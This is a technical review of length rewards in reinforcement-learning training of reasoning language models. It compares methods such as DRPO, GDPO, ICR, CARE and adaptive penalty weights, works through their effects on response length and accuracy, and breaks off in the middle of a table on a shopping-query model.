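Li and colleagues, who developed DRPO, give another reason why a correct-only length reward can reduce accuracy. A long correct response can score below the average of its group. In their example, three correct responses get rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and three wrong ones get 0. The average is 0.255, so the 4,000-token correct response, with a reward of 0.2, falls below it.

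These rewards have a mean of 0.255 and a standard deviation of 0.301, so the 4,000-token response gets an advantage of (0.2 − 0.255) / 0.301 = −0.18, or −0.17 with unrounded rewards.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the penalty weight. Li and colleagues do not state theirs, but their rewards match Arora and Zanette's formula with a weight of 1. The table repeats the calculation with the Qwen3-8B run's weight of 0.2. Each entry is a reward, with the advantage in brackets.

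| Response | No length penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens, correct | 1 (+1.00) | 0.73 (+1.58) | 0.95 (+1.09) |
| 2,500 tokens, correct | 1 (+1.00) | 0.60 (+1.14) | 0.92 (+1.04) |
| 4,000 tokens, correct | 1 (+1.00) | 0.20 (−0.17) | 0.84 (+0.86) |
| Each wrong response | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.85) | 0 (−1.00) |

At a weight of 0.2, training still reinforces the long correct response almost as strongly as the others. That response's advantage turns negative only when the weight exceeds about 0.91.

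In the Qwen3-8B run, a correct response could therefore get a negative advantage only if at least fifteen of the sixteen responses in its group were correct. For example, in a group with one wrong response, fourteen correct responses of equal length and one longer correct response, the longer one gets an advantage of −0.20. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same problem in groups where fifteen of sixteen responses are correct. At moderate weights, then, GRPO discourages correct answers mainly on easy problems.

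Li and colleagues also tested six published rewards on an invented group of eight correct and two wrong responses, using weights close to those in the original work. Every reward gave at least one correct response a negative advantage. ShorterBetter's reward gave −2.53 to a correct response of 6,400 tokens, but only −0.35 and −0.28 to the two wrong ones, which were much shorter.

The model can keep solving a problem even when a long correct response to it gets a negative advantage, because training still reinforces the shorter correct answers in the group. The negative advantage does harm if the long response contained habits, such as checking a result, that other problems require.

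### How DRPO separates the two signals

DRPO, short for Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization, compares the lengths of correct responses only with each other. Each correct response gets a weight that depends on its length, and training raises its likelihood in proportion to that weight. The weight is

w = exp(s/λ) / (average of exp(s/λ) over the correct responses)

where s is 1 minus the response's length divided by the maximum length, and λ controls how much length matters. The weights average 1 and can never be negative. A separate term lowers the likelihood of wrong responses without regard to their length.

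With a maximum of 8,000 tokens and λ at 0.1, the three correct responses in the example get weights of 1.86, 0.99 and 0.15. Raising λ to 0.5 brings the weights closer together, at 1.21, 1.06 and 0.73. In both cases, the long correct response is reinforced less than the other two but is not penalized.

DRPO also does not magnify small differences in length. For correct responses of 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 tokens, the weights at λ = 0.1 are 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99. GRPO with a linear length penalty would give them advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22 in a group where every response is correct.

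Li and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters for 1,000 steps. Compared with the same method without a length reward, DRPO cut the 7B model's average response from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.6%. Arora and Zanette's method shortened responses by 38% and lowered accuracy by 7.1%. That method does not divide by the standard deviation, so the division cannot be the only reason length rewards reduce accuracy.

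On GSM8K, DRPO cut the 1.5B model's responses by 77% and accuracy fell by 1.1%. Accuracy fell more on harder tests. Li and colleagues tested each model every 200 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best accuracy, so a collapse late in training would not appear in their results.

Wei and colleagues retrained models with several methods under matched conditions, limiting responses to 4,000 tokens during training. Across five mathematics tests, DRPO averaged 50.7% with the 1.5B model and 64.0% with the 7B model, compared with 48.1% and 59.3% for GRPO with a length reward. But DRPO's responses were about 40% longer, which may account for some of the difference. Both methods scored below the models before this training, which reached 51.9% and 68.2%.

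### GRPO-λ: length pressure for the best fifth of groups

Dai and colleagues' own repair changes where the length penalty applies. At each step, GRPO-λ ranks the groups by their share of correct responses. The top 20% keep the length penalty, and the rest receive a plain reward of 1 or 0 for correctness. (In this method, λ stands for the 20%.)

Accuracy stayed stable for 100 steps. The final model averaged 83.4%, with responses 47% shorter than the original model's. The abstract reports a 1.48-point improvement in accuracy, measured against the plain penalty stopped early. This is a small gain at about the same response length, and it appears to come from single runs. The main benefit is that a developer does not have to guess when to stop training.

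The groups with the highest share of correct responses are often all correct, so GRPO-λ keeps the length penalty in the groups where it is strongest. If all-correct groups caused the collapse, the method limits their influence without removing it. In a batch of 128 groups, the penalty applies to the top 20%, or about 26. If 50 groups were all correct, at least 24 of them would have no length term and contribute nothing to the update, while the mixed groups outside the top 20% would train the model on correctness alone.

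By step 100, GRPO-λ had applied the penalty to about 2,600 groups. The ordinary penalty had been applied to that many by step 20, well before accuracy fell. Dai and colleagues argue that GRPO-λ settles at the shortest length that preserves accuracy, about 5,000 tokens on AMC 2023. But shorter correct answers earn more reward at any length, and the method always penalises length in 20% of groups, even if accuracy is falling. Short-RL and ACOER instead reduce the pressure to shorten answers when accuracy drops. A longer run would show whether GRPO-λ prevents the collapse or only delays it.

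### The case against the training algorithm

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that poor optimisation, rather than the length penalty, is what costs accuracy. They used the simplest penalty available, which gives 0 to any response over 4,000 tokens, and trained models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With GRPO, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME fell steadily. They then made three changes to the training:

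- They subtracted each group's mean reward as before, but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's own.
- They let a single update raise a token's probability further. GRPO normally stops pushing once the probability has risen by 20%, and they raised this limit to 28%. The tokens that had hit the limit often included words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin a new line of reasoning.
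- They discarded groups whose responses were all right or all wrong, and sampled more problems until the batch was full.

With all three changes, the 7B model's average response on five mathematics tests fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens, and its accuracy rose slightly on every test. The 1.5B model's responses became 77% shorter, and its accuracy on AIME rose from 29.8% to 34.4%. The team also tried the new training with three other length penalties, which gave different balances between accuracy and length, but none produced responses that were both more accurate and shorter than those from the simple cut-off.

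The recipe did not always preserve accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model lost 2.9 points on AIME, which the team attributes to public training data that was too easy for it. They recovered the lost points by merging some of the changes from training back into the original model.

These experiments show that the choice of algorithm matters, but not that a different algorithm would have prevented the collapse on Qwen3-8B. All four penalties use a fixed target of 4,000 tokens. Under the cut-off, shortening a response that is already within the limit does not increase its reward, whereas Dai and colleagues' reward always favours the shorter of two correct responses.

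Dividing by the batch's standard deviation would probably have helped, though. That standard deviation comes mostly from differences in correctness, so the weight of 0.2 would no longer cancel in all-correct groups. The gap of 2 between short and long responses in the earlier example would shrink to roughly 0.2 or 0.3.

The team's account of easy problems is less convincing. They found that groups in which every response earned the full reward grew to nearly 40% of the batch. They suggest that the model overfitted to these easy problems and became too brief. Under a simple cut-off, however, all the responses in such a group earn 1, so their advantages are zero and cannot push the model towards brevity. Discarding these groups may have helped because it left each batch with more groups that had non-zero advantages. With a reward like Dai and colleagues', the same 40% of groups would push for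 shorter responses at full strength.

Their proof that GRPO becomes more biased as rewards get noisier is also flawed, because it defines bias as the difference between the normalised and unnormalised advantages. Multiplying every reward by ten changes this difference but not GRPO's update.

### Changing the reward and the algorithm separately

Much of the same team later tested both explanations in one experiment. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises the correctness and length rewards separately before adding them. When every answer in a group is correct, the correctness part is then zero and the length part keeps the weight the developer gave it.

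They trained the 7B model with GRPO and GDPO. With each method, one version gave a length reward to every response of up to 4,000 tokens, and another gave it only to the correct ones. The table gives accuracy on AIME, with the share of responses over 4,000 tokens in brackets. The original model scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its responses over the limit.

| Algorithm | Length reward for any answer | Length reward only for correct answers |
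|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) |
| GDPO | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |

Both changes raised accuracy on AIME by similar amounts. But part of the improvement from the correct-only reward may come from longer responses, since many more of them exceeded the length limit. Averaged over all five tests, the correct-only reward left accuracy at 68.3% with GRPO and raised it from 68.9% to 70.3% with GDPO.

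GDPO did less well in Wei and colleagues' matched runs. It scored 45.5% to GRPO's 48.1% with the 1.5B model, and 59.8% to GRPO's 59.3% with the 7B model. Those runs still provide strong evidence that the algorithm matters. GRPO training with a correctness-only reward and a 4,000-token response limit lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy from 51.9% to 44.6%. Wei and colleagues' own training procedure scored 50.6% with the same reward. They attribute the gap to differences in normalisation across the batch and in optimiser settings.

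Removing GRPO's division without replacing it does not always work. When the GDPO team tried this on a task that required models to call software tools in a set format, none of the final answers were formatted correctly, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

### Collapse without a length reward

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) make a different case against GRPO in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. With a plain correctness reward, the advantages are zero when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, so only the penalty for departing from the reference model remains. They trained a 1.5B model on four olympiad problems it could not solve. They report that the model soon produced outputs of fewer than 80 tokens, although the reward did not depend on length.

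They suggest that shorter responses get a smaller penalty for departing from the reference model. This explanation is incomplete, because a model identical to its reference gets no penalty at any length, so something else must have moved it away from the reference first. Their chart also shows the shortest response rather than the average one. In a second run, on eight easy problems, progress stalled once the model solved them all.

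Fatemi and colleagues recommend PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second model to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing responses within a group. Under the usual settings, the final reward mainly affects the last few dozen tokens, and the loss averages over the whole response. The reward, whether positive or negative, therefore counts for less per token as the response gets longer. PPO can thus shorten correct responses without a length reward.

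After PPO training on eight mathematics problems, the 1.5B model's average response over four tests fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, but only because of a 12.5-point gain on general science and engineering questions. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points on each of the three mathematics tests.

Their analysis of GRPO complements the explanation based on all-correct groups. In those groups, the reward includes a length term and GRPO's division magnifies it, so both the reward and the algorithm contribute to the pressure for brevity.

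Wang's experiments with language-model agents support such a joint explanation. Training stayed healthy both in the run without GRPO's division and in a run that kept the division but discarded the groups in which every attempt failed. Those groups made up 23% to 77% of the samples at each step.

A similar test on Qwen3-8B would keep Dai and colleagues' reward and GRPO's division but discard groups in which every answer is correct. If the model still collapsed, the more likely cause would be that it repeatedly traded accuracy for brevity in mixed groups.

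## When shortening starts to cost accuracy

A length reward can gradually lower accuracy without causing a sudden collapse. Responses shorten at a steady pace, but training moves from cutting repetition to cutting reasoning that the model needs. How far accuracy falls depends partly on how heavily the reward penalizes each token.

### The break-even sum

Suppose the reward is correctness minus a fixed penalty per token, c − λ × L. If a model solves a problem with probability p and writes L tokens on average, its expected reward is p − λ × L. Extra reasoning therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than λ times the number of extra tokens. With λ at 0.005, ten more tokens have to add more than five percentage points, and the penalty for 200 tokens cancels the entire reward for a correct answer.

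Cutting repetition always increases expected reward, because it removes a penalty of λ per token without reducing accuracy. Cutting useful reasoning also increases expected reward whenever the removed tokens added less than λ each to the chance of success.

### A run in which reward rose and accuracy fell

In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this reward with λ = 0.005 to train Llama-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked solutions to school word problems. The run was a baseline for their own method, which replaces parts of the written reasoning with internal vectors. The table gives results before GRPO training and after 30 and 50 steps. The last column is p − λ × L, calculated from the averages.

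| Test | Accuracy | Average tokens | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% → 41.6% → 35.6% | 78.4 → 48.2 → 29.4 | 0.15 → 0.18 → 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% → 12.2% → 8.1% | 97.3 → 59.7 → 39.5 | −0.33 → −0.18 → −0.12 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% → 92.2% → 83.9% | 41.3 → 27.7 → 17.7 | 0.77 → 0.78 → 0.75 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% → 60.7% → 54.3% | 40.1 → 25.7 → 16.6 | 0.44 → 0.48 → 0.46 |

On GSM8K, the model's accuracy fell by 18.3 points, which lowered its reward by 0.183, and its answers became 49 tokens shorter, which raised its reward by 0.245. The average reward therefore rose by 0.06 while the model got worse at mathematics. The optimiser worked as intended, but the length penalty was too large. The 49 tokens had been adding about 0.37 points of accuracy each, while the penalty for each token was equivalent to 0.5 points. At a λ of 0.003, the original model would have had the higher reward,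 0.30 against 0.27.

Xie and colleagues also trained a version of the model to answer without reasoning. Comparing it with the original model shows how much reasoning helped on each test.

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning | Points gained per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 41.7% | 97.8% | 1.36 |
| SVAMP | 43.7% | 64.3% | 0.51 |
| GSM8K | 21.2% | 53.9% | 0.42 |
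| GSM-Hard | 5.0% | 15.3% | 0.11 |

With a penalty of 0.5 points per token, full reasoning clearly increases the reward only on MultiArith. On GSM-Hard, it triples accuracy, but the implied reward is still negative at all three checkpoints, so an empty output would score higher. A fixed penalty per token discourages reasoning most on hard problems, where solutions are longest and each token improves accuracy least.

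On MultiArith and SVAMP, the implied reward rose until step 30 and then fell, so the last 20 steps shortened answers past the point where even this reward was highest. The drops are small enough to be due to chance. They could also come from groups in which every answer is correct, where λ cancels under GRPO. Such groups are common when a model solves 98% of the problems.

The run included a penalty for departing from the reference model. Its weight was 0.04, forty times the weight in ShorterBetter, but the penalty did not stop the decline.

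### The same sum when only correct answers pay for length

If the length term applies only to correct answers, the average reward becomes roughly p × (1 − λ × L), assuming correct responses are of average length. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time is then penalized for length in only 15% of its attempts, so long reasoning on hard problems lowers its average reward much less than if every answer were penalized.

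This condition changes which Llama model scores higher on GSM8K and GSM-Hard. With λ still at 0.005, the reward would have fallen from 0.33 before training to 0.30 after 50 steps on GSM8K, and from 0.079 to 0.065 on GSM-Hard. On MultiArith and SVAMP, the shorter responses at step 30 would still have earned more reward, by just under 0.02. The condition therefore removes the incentive for the worst accuracy losses but leaves some incentive to shorten. It does not guarantee stable training, as the Qwen3-8B collapse showed.

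The weight on length still matters when only correct answers are rewarded. Xie and colleagues trained their own method with a reward of 1 − 0.01 × L for correct answers, where L is the number of written reasoning tokens. A correct answer with more than 100 reasoning tokens therefore gets a lower reward than a wrong one.

### The fading link between brevity and correctness

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, looked for a sign in the training data that shortening responses is becoming harmful. For each group of responses to the same problem, they calculated the correlation between length and correctness, then averaged this over the batch. A negative value means that shorter responses are more often right.

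They did this for two length penalties, Kimi's and one with fixed length bounds. Under both, the correlation started negative and moved towards zero as responses shrank. Shorter responses therefore tended to be better early in training, but this advantage faded.

Wang and colleagues also tested penalty weights of 0.5, 1 and 2. With larger weights, response length and accuracy both fell faster. On three sets of competition problems, larger weights also reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

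They propose calling a model's state overthinking when the correlation is negative and underthinking when it is positive. The change of sign is a late warning, because training accuracy was already falling while the correlation was still rising towards zero. A negative correlation also does not prove that shortening answers is safe. Wrong attempts often run long because the model is stuck, and their length is weak evidence of whether a correct solution could have been shorter.

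The length limit may explain part of the trend. Training cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, which by itself links length to failure. As responses get shorter, fewer reach the limit, so the link weakens even if the reasoning is as good as before. The correlation can also be calculated only for groups with both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't measure the pressure to shorten in groups where every answer is right or every answer is wrong.

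### Reinforcing the shortest correct response

Implicit Compression Regularization (ICR), a method from Wang and colleagues, keeps the reward at 1 or 0 and changes the update instead of adding a penalty. In each group, the update gives the shortest correct response an extra increase in probability. If a group has no correct response, no response gets this increase.

When every response in a group is correct, ICR still favours shorter ones. But the size of this effect does not depend on the group's standard deviation, and no correct response gets a negative advantage for being long.

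The table gives average accuracy and tokens over seven mathematics tests. The fixed-bounds penalty used bounds of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-distilled 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4%, 8,809 | 68.9%, 9,250 | 55.6%, 7,624 |
| Correctness only | 69.5%, 5,689 | 70.6%, 5,998 | 60.6%, 7,384 |
| ICR | 71.3%, 4,716 | 71.7%, 5,133 | 61.7%, 6,448 |
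| Fixed-bounds penalty | 66.3%, 4,712 | 67.6%, 4,311 | 61.6%, 5,585 |
| ShorterBetter | 60.9%, 3,302 | 65.3%, 4,075 | 61.1%, 5,144 |
| Kimi's penalty | 60.3%, 2,993 | 64.4%, 3,967 | 60.6%, 5,792 |

The most informative comparison is between ICR and the fixed-bounds penalty on Qwen3-4B, because the two models write almost equally long responses. ICR is 5 points more accurate on average and 12 points more accurate on AIME 2024, where the lengths also match closely. The accuracy a model loses therefore depends on which responses training shortens and how, as well as on their final length.

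The accuracy losses on Qwen3-4B are consistent with a slow decline. Kimi's penalty shortened responses on GSM8K by 73% and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. On AIME 2024, it shortened them by 64%, and accuracy fell by 18 points.

The same penalties did almost no harm to the distilled 7B model, probably in part because they shortened its outputs much less. Kimi's penalty removed 24% of its tokens, compared with 66% for Qwen3-4B. ShorterBetter reports good results on the 7B model, but these may therefore not carry over to other models.

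Correctness-only training with the 8,192-token cap had already shortened Qwen3-4B's responses by 35%, and ICR shortened them by only another 17%. Nothing in ICR stops the push toward shorter responses, because the shortest of several correct responses will usually be below the group's average length even when length and correctness are unrelated. When Wang and colleagues trained with this push alone, without the ordinary correctness update, accuracy fell to 68.4% at about the same length. The results come from single training runs.

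In another variant, they also rewarded wrong responses for being short. This shortened responses less, to an average of 5,888 tokens instead of 4,716, as in Han and colleagues' ablation.

### Spreading the penalty over the steps of a response

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a penalty on total length discourages a decisive step as much as a repeated check. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) divided each chain of thought into chunks of roughly equal length and measured how much each chunk raised the model's log-probability of the correct answer. Only 4% of chunks raised it by more than 0.5, and longer responses contained a smaller share of these chunks.

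SWAP sets the target length at the median length of the correct responses in a group. It penalizes longer responses in proportion to the excess and applies most of that penalty to the chunks that helped least. The step-level signal affects only correct responses.

Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with SWAP raised its accuracy from 42.3% to 46.5% on six tests of mathematics, science and programming, with 56% fewer tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 57.8% to 59.5% with 50% fewer tokens. The other published methods in the comparison were less accurate on average, but how they spread the penalty is not the only way they differ from SWAP.

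The measure can also score useful steps too low. A step that rules out a tempting wrong answer, or sets up a calculation that helps only later, may not immediately raise the probability of the right answer. SWAP limits this problem by also giving each token credit for progress made in later chunks.

### Why accuracy peaks at a middle length

Accuracy rises as responses become long enough to include the needed reasoning, but in many cases it falls again as they get longer, rather than levelling off as it might if the extra text were merely unnecessary. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many versions of three small models, using several methods of length control at different strengths, and plotted each version's accuracy against its average response length.

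Accuracy often rose with response length, peaked and then levelled off or declined. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version trained without a length penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. The accuracy of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model also peaked on all four mathematics tests and on programming tests.

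To explain the decline, Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem and grouped those with the same answer. *Mode accuracy* is the share of problems on which the most common answer is right. *Mode leakage* is the average share of responses that give any other answer.

For example, suppose two models each answer problems A and B ten times:

- The model with medium-length responses gets A right nine times. On B, it gives the right answer three times, the same wrong answer five times and other wrong answers twice.
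- The model with long responses gets A right six times and B right four times, and its wrong answers are all different.

The medium model gets 60% of its responses right, compared with 50% for the long model. But its most common answer is right on only one of the two problems, while the long model's is right on both. Mode leakage is 30% for the medium model and 50% for the long one.

Nohara and colleagues found this pattern. As responses got longer, the most common answer was right more often, but individual responses scattered more widely around it. The gain outweighed the scatter at first, but not at longer lengths. On MATH-500, two of the three models also gave scattered answers at short lengths, where the most common answer was wrong more often.

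The two kinds of error need different remedies. Sampling a long-winded model several times and taking the most common answer would recover some of the lost accuracy, but would take considerably more compute. This helps less when a model reasons too briefly, because its most common answer is less reliable.

Nohara and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The peak remained when they compared versions after equal computing time and when they raised the testing limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. But the second test does not rule out endless responses. Most responses that exceeded 32,000 tokens also exceeded 64,000, so some might never end, which would lower accuracy under any limit.

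On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests, accuracy kept rising with length for two of the models instead of peaking, from 27.4% to 35.6% on Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% on Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues suggest that even these models' longest responses were still below the best length for those problems. If so, a single length target would be too short for some problems and too long for others.

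### Length matters most on partly solvable problems

*To Think or Not to Think* sampled 64 responses per problem from three Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH500, and sorted the problems by how often the model solved them. On problems solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of the correct responses, and was lower for shorter and longer responses. On easier and harder problems, length made little difference to accuracy.

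Part of this pattern follows from how the problems were sorted. Qwen3-1.7B solved 284 of the 396 easy MATH500 problems in all 64 attempts, so its accuracy on those problems could not vary with length. The samples also cover only the model's usual range of lengths, so they cannot show whether the model would still solve easy problems if its responses were 90% shorter.

The next experiment trained the models on all responses with the reward c − L / 6,144, where c is the correctness term and L is the response length in tokens. Under this reward, 614 extra tokens must raise the chance of success by ten percentage points to offset the length penalty. On many problems that Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B had solved 25% to 50% of the time, responses became shorter and more accurate. This shows that harder problems do not always need more tokens, although the correctness term may have produced some of the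 improvement.

### Why Qwen3-4B's responses grew again

With more training under the short reward, the three models went different ways:

- Qwen3-1.7B's responses shrank gradually, then collapsed after about step 35.
- Qwen3-4B's responses shrank at first, then grew longer.
- Qwen3-8B's responses stayed short, with a modest increase late in training, and its accuracy held up among responses that contained a readable answer.

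The growth in length on Qwen3-4B came from wrong responses. Correct ones kept getting shorter, but wrong ones were still much longer. A falling share of responses contained an answer that the checker could read, though accuracy among those responses stayed stable. The paper suggests that continued pressure to shorten responses damaged the model's ability to finish a solution, which led to invalid or incoherent output.

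The reward cannot have favoured this outcome, since a wrong response at the 6,144-token limit gets −1, the lowest possible score. But GRPO may have been slow to correct it. The loss averages over the tokens of each response, so it penalises each token of a long wrong response less than each token of a short one. With this kind of averaging, Nohara and colleagues saw wrong responses from another small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, grow much longer than right ones. A group also contributes nothing to the update if every response in it runs to the limit and fails.

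The number of updates per batch may also have contributed. *To Think or Not to Think* sampled 4,096 responses per step and updated the model after every 256, so it made sixteen updates per batch on responses from an increasingly outdated model. In preliminary tests without a length reward, Nohara and colleagues found that sixteen updates per batch reduced both length and accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, while a single update per batch kept training stable. The number of updates cannot be the whole explanation, because correctness-only training in *To Think or Not to Think* used the same settings and improved all three models.

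Average length is an unreliable measure of whether a model is reasoning enough. On Qwen3-4B, average length rose while the useful reasoning in correct responses was still shrinking. Logging length separately for correct and incorrect responses, along with the share of readable answers, would make this visible.

### A length term that can change sign

The repair in the same paper, called CARE, chooses the direction of the length term for each problem. It sorts the group by length, divides it into a shorter and a longer half, and compares their accuracy. The reward is

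r = c + d × L / 6,144

where d is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they are equally accurate. If three of the eight shortest responses are right and five of the eight longest are, d is +1, and every response to that problem earns more for being longer.

Because L never exceeds 6,144, a correct response never scores below a wrong one. When the responses in a group are all wrong or all correct, d is 0, so length has no effect.

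Rewarding longer responses on every problem, by adding L / 6,144 to the reward, made them grow to near the limit. The share of responses with a readable answer fell to about 35% on Qwen3-1.7B and 40% on Qwen3-8B, and the extra text contained more repetition. CARE is partly protected against this because responses that hit the limit before finishing lower the accuracy of the longer half, which turns the sign of the length reward back to negative.

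The sign is also noisy. If only one response in sixteen is right, d depends entirely on which half it falls in. The paper tested this by recalculating the sign from random subsets of each group. Where the full group of sixteen gave a non-zero sign, a subset of eight gave the same sign about 74% of the time. Agreement across all groups was higher, at 93% to 95%, because most groups have a sign of zero. These figures imply that the length term was active in at most about a fifth to a quarter of groups.

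In the main results, Qwen3-4B trained with CARE averaged 57.4% accuracy and 6,907 tokens per response across four mathematics tests, compared with 54.8% and 7,767 for correctness-only training. The accuracy gain falls from 2.6 points to 0.7 when averaged over the paper's three repeated evaluations. The repeated evaluations give average gains of 1.7 points for the 1.7B model and 0.6 for the 8B model. The paper repeated only the testing, so these averages don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The shorter responses are a more certain benefit than the accuracy gains, with 8% to 11% fewer tokens than correctness-only training in the main results.

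### A fixed weight and one that adapts to accuracy

CARE changes the length term for each problem. Su and Cardie, in *Thinking Fast and Right*, kept one weight for all problems but adjusted it during training. Their reward is c − λ × L for every response, right or wrong. After each step, λ changes to

λ + η × (current accuracy − reference accuracy)

and never drops below zero. The reference is the model's accuracy before shortening, and η sets how fast λ reacts. If accuracy is above the reference, the price of a token rises, and if it is below, the price falls.

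The experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model whose responses averaged about 5,000 tokens. The reference accuracy was 62%, and both η and the starting λ were 0.001. With a fixed λ, length and accuracy fell gradually for about 100 steps and then dropped sharply. If the fixed run also used 0.001, this is unsurprising, because the penalty for 1,000 tokens would equal the reward for a correct answer, and any longer response would score below an empty one even if it were correct.

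With the adaptive weight, λ rose for roughly the first 50 steps, fell to zero by about step 100 and stayed near zero after that. Responses settled at 1,500 to 2,000 tokens. On the test sets, the model used less than half as many tokens as before and lost less than four points of accuracy. Correct and incorrect responses shrank by similar proportions.

The length penalty was almost zero by the end of training, so the final length does not reflect a lasting balance between accuracy and length. The adaptive weight worked more like an automatic stopping rule, switching the penalty off once accuracy had dropped. Under GRPO, the weight needs to reach exactly zero because normalization can cancel out even a tiny weight, leaving the penalty at full strength. ACOER's weight never goes below 0.01, so it cannot switch the penalty off in this way.

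The rule works only if it lowers the penalty quickly enough. When accuracy is ten points below the reference, an η of 0.001 takes λ from 0.001 to zero in ten steps. An η of 0.0001 takes a hundred steps, and in that run the model collapsed before the penalty had fallen enough. An η of 0.01 made λ fluctuate with the noise in each batch, but training remained stable because λ kept returning to zero.

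The reference accuracy also has to be about right. When Su and Cardie set it to 70%, λ reached zero within ten steps and responses stayed longer than necessary. When they set it to 50%, λ rose until about step 120. By then it was too large to come down quickly, and the model collapsed. They had estimated the 62% reference accuracy from a single batch of 64 problems, so it could easily be off by several points.

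## Answers that cannot be checked exactly: a shopping-query model

Length rewards that use correctness, whether as a term, a condition or a target, require a way to tell which answers are right, but many tasks have no single right answer. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a model that predicts what a shopper will search for next. For someone who has just bought hiking shoes, socks, a backpack or trekking poles would all be reasonable predictions. The developers therefore replaced correctness with a quality score. When they added a length penalty that did not depend on this score, the model stopped reasoning.

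### How the quality score works

The model reads a summary, usually 100 to 300 tokens long, of the shopper's recent searches, clicks and purchases. It then writes a rationale and a single query, and only the rationale counts towards reasoning length. The version that runs on phones learns from this model and writes no visible reasoning.

The quality score Q is a weighted sum, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

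Q = w₁ × (agreement with the recorded query) + w₂ × (support in the shopper's behaviour) + w₃ × (judge's score)

The recorded query is the one the shopper typed. The judge is Qwen3-14B, a general language model with 14 billion parameters. Its input includes the shopper's history, the recorded query and the predicted one, but not the length of the reasoning. It rates seven aspects of the predicted query, which the developers combine into three scores: semantic grounding (whether the shopper's behaviour supports the query), logic and expression. A predicted query is acceptable if Q is above a threshold and the query passes a set of fixed checks. Minimum standards for grounding and logic prevent a query from qualifying on good wording alone.

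A response that fails any of the fixed checks is a hard failure, and in the full design it gets a reward of −1 whatever its other scores. A response fails if its query is empty or unreadable, if it gives several queries, if it adds an explanation after the query, if it is cut off, or if it includes an important detail, such as a brand, that has no support. An empty rationale is not a hard failure, so these checks protect the query but not the reasoning.

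The developers also use GRPO. Because Q is graded, GRPO can rank the queries in a group by Q as well as length, even when none is acceptable. But it also magnifies any noise in the judge's ratings.

### Seven versions of the model

RecGPT-Mobile compares a baseline, A0, with six versions trained under different rewards. Quality is the average Q as a percentage, and the last column gives the median number of reasoning tokens.

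| Version | Reward | Quality | Acceptable queries | Hard failures | Outputs with reasoning | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | baseline | 65.5% | 48.0% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 |
| A1 | quality only | 73.2% | 64.5% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
| A2 | quality and an ungated length penalty | 64.8% | 42.1% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| A3 | quality gate and a fixed budget | 74.0% | 67.5% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
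| A4 | A3 with a budget for each request | 75.2% | 69.0% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 24 |
| A5 | A4 with an adaptive penalty weight | 75.7% | 70.0% | 2.6% | 97.6% | 20 |
| A6 | A5 with a multiplicative reward and rank protection | 78.6% | 74.0% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

Training on quality alone improved the queries but made the reasoning longer. A2, trained with the ungated penalty, reached 72.8% quality at an early checkpoint with a median of 6 reasoning tokens, almost matching A1's final quality with a tenth of the reasoning. With further training, A2 stopped reasoning before it answered, its quality fell by 8 points, and its hard failures rose above the baseline's.

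The last six tokens seem to have mattered far more than the first fifty or so. If the missing reasoning caused the whole 8-point loss, each of those six tokens added about 1.3 points, and a penalty below 0.013 per token should on average have left them in place. The report gives no formula for A2's penalty, so the penalty may have been too large. But a small penalty might also have failed, because its weight largely cancels out in groups whose queries are about equally good.

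Such groups are probably common, because many requests need little reasoning. In a separate experiment, the team gave a model written rationales and measured how much its queries' overlap with the recorded ones (from 0 to 1) improved. Overlap rose only from 0.302 to 0.326 for requests with a direct signal, such as a product the shopper had just searched for. It rose from 0.224 to 0.309 when the query depended on a past purchase, and from 0.105 to 0.191 when the shopper had several competing interests. A model that learns to skip reasoning on the direct requests could also skip it on the others.

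These gains may overstate the value of reasoning. In the team's sample prompt, the model that writes the rationale can see the recorded query. The team masks that query wherever it appears in the rationale, but the model's choice of evidence could still reveal it.

### Why the collapsed model could look good

A2's queries still read like real searches. The judge's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, show what had gone wrong.

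| Version | Semantic grounding | Logic | Expression | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
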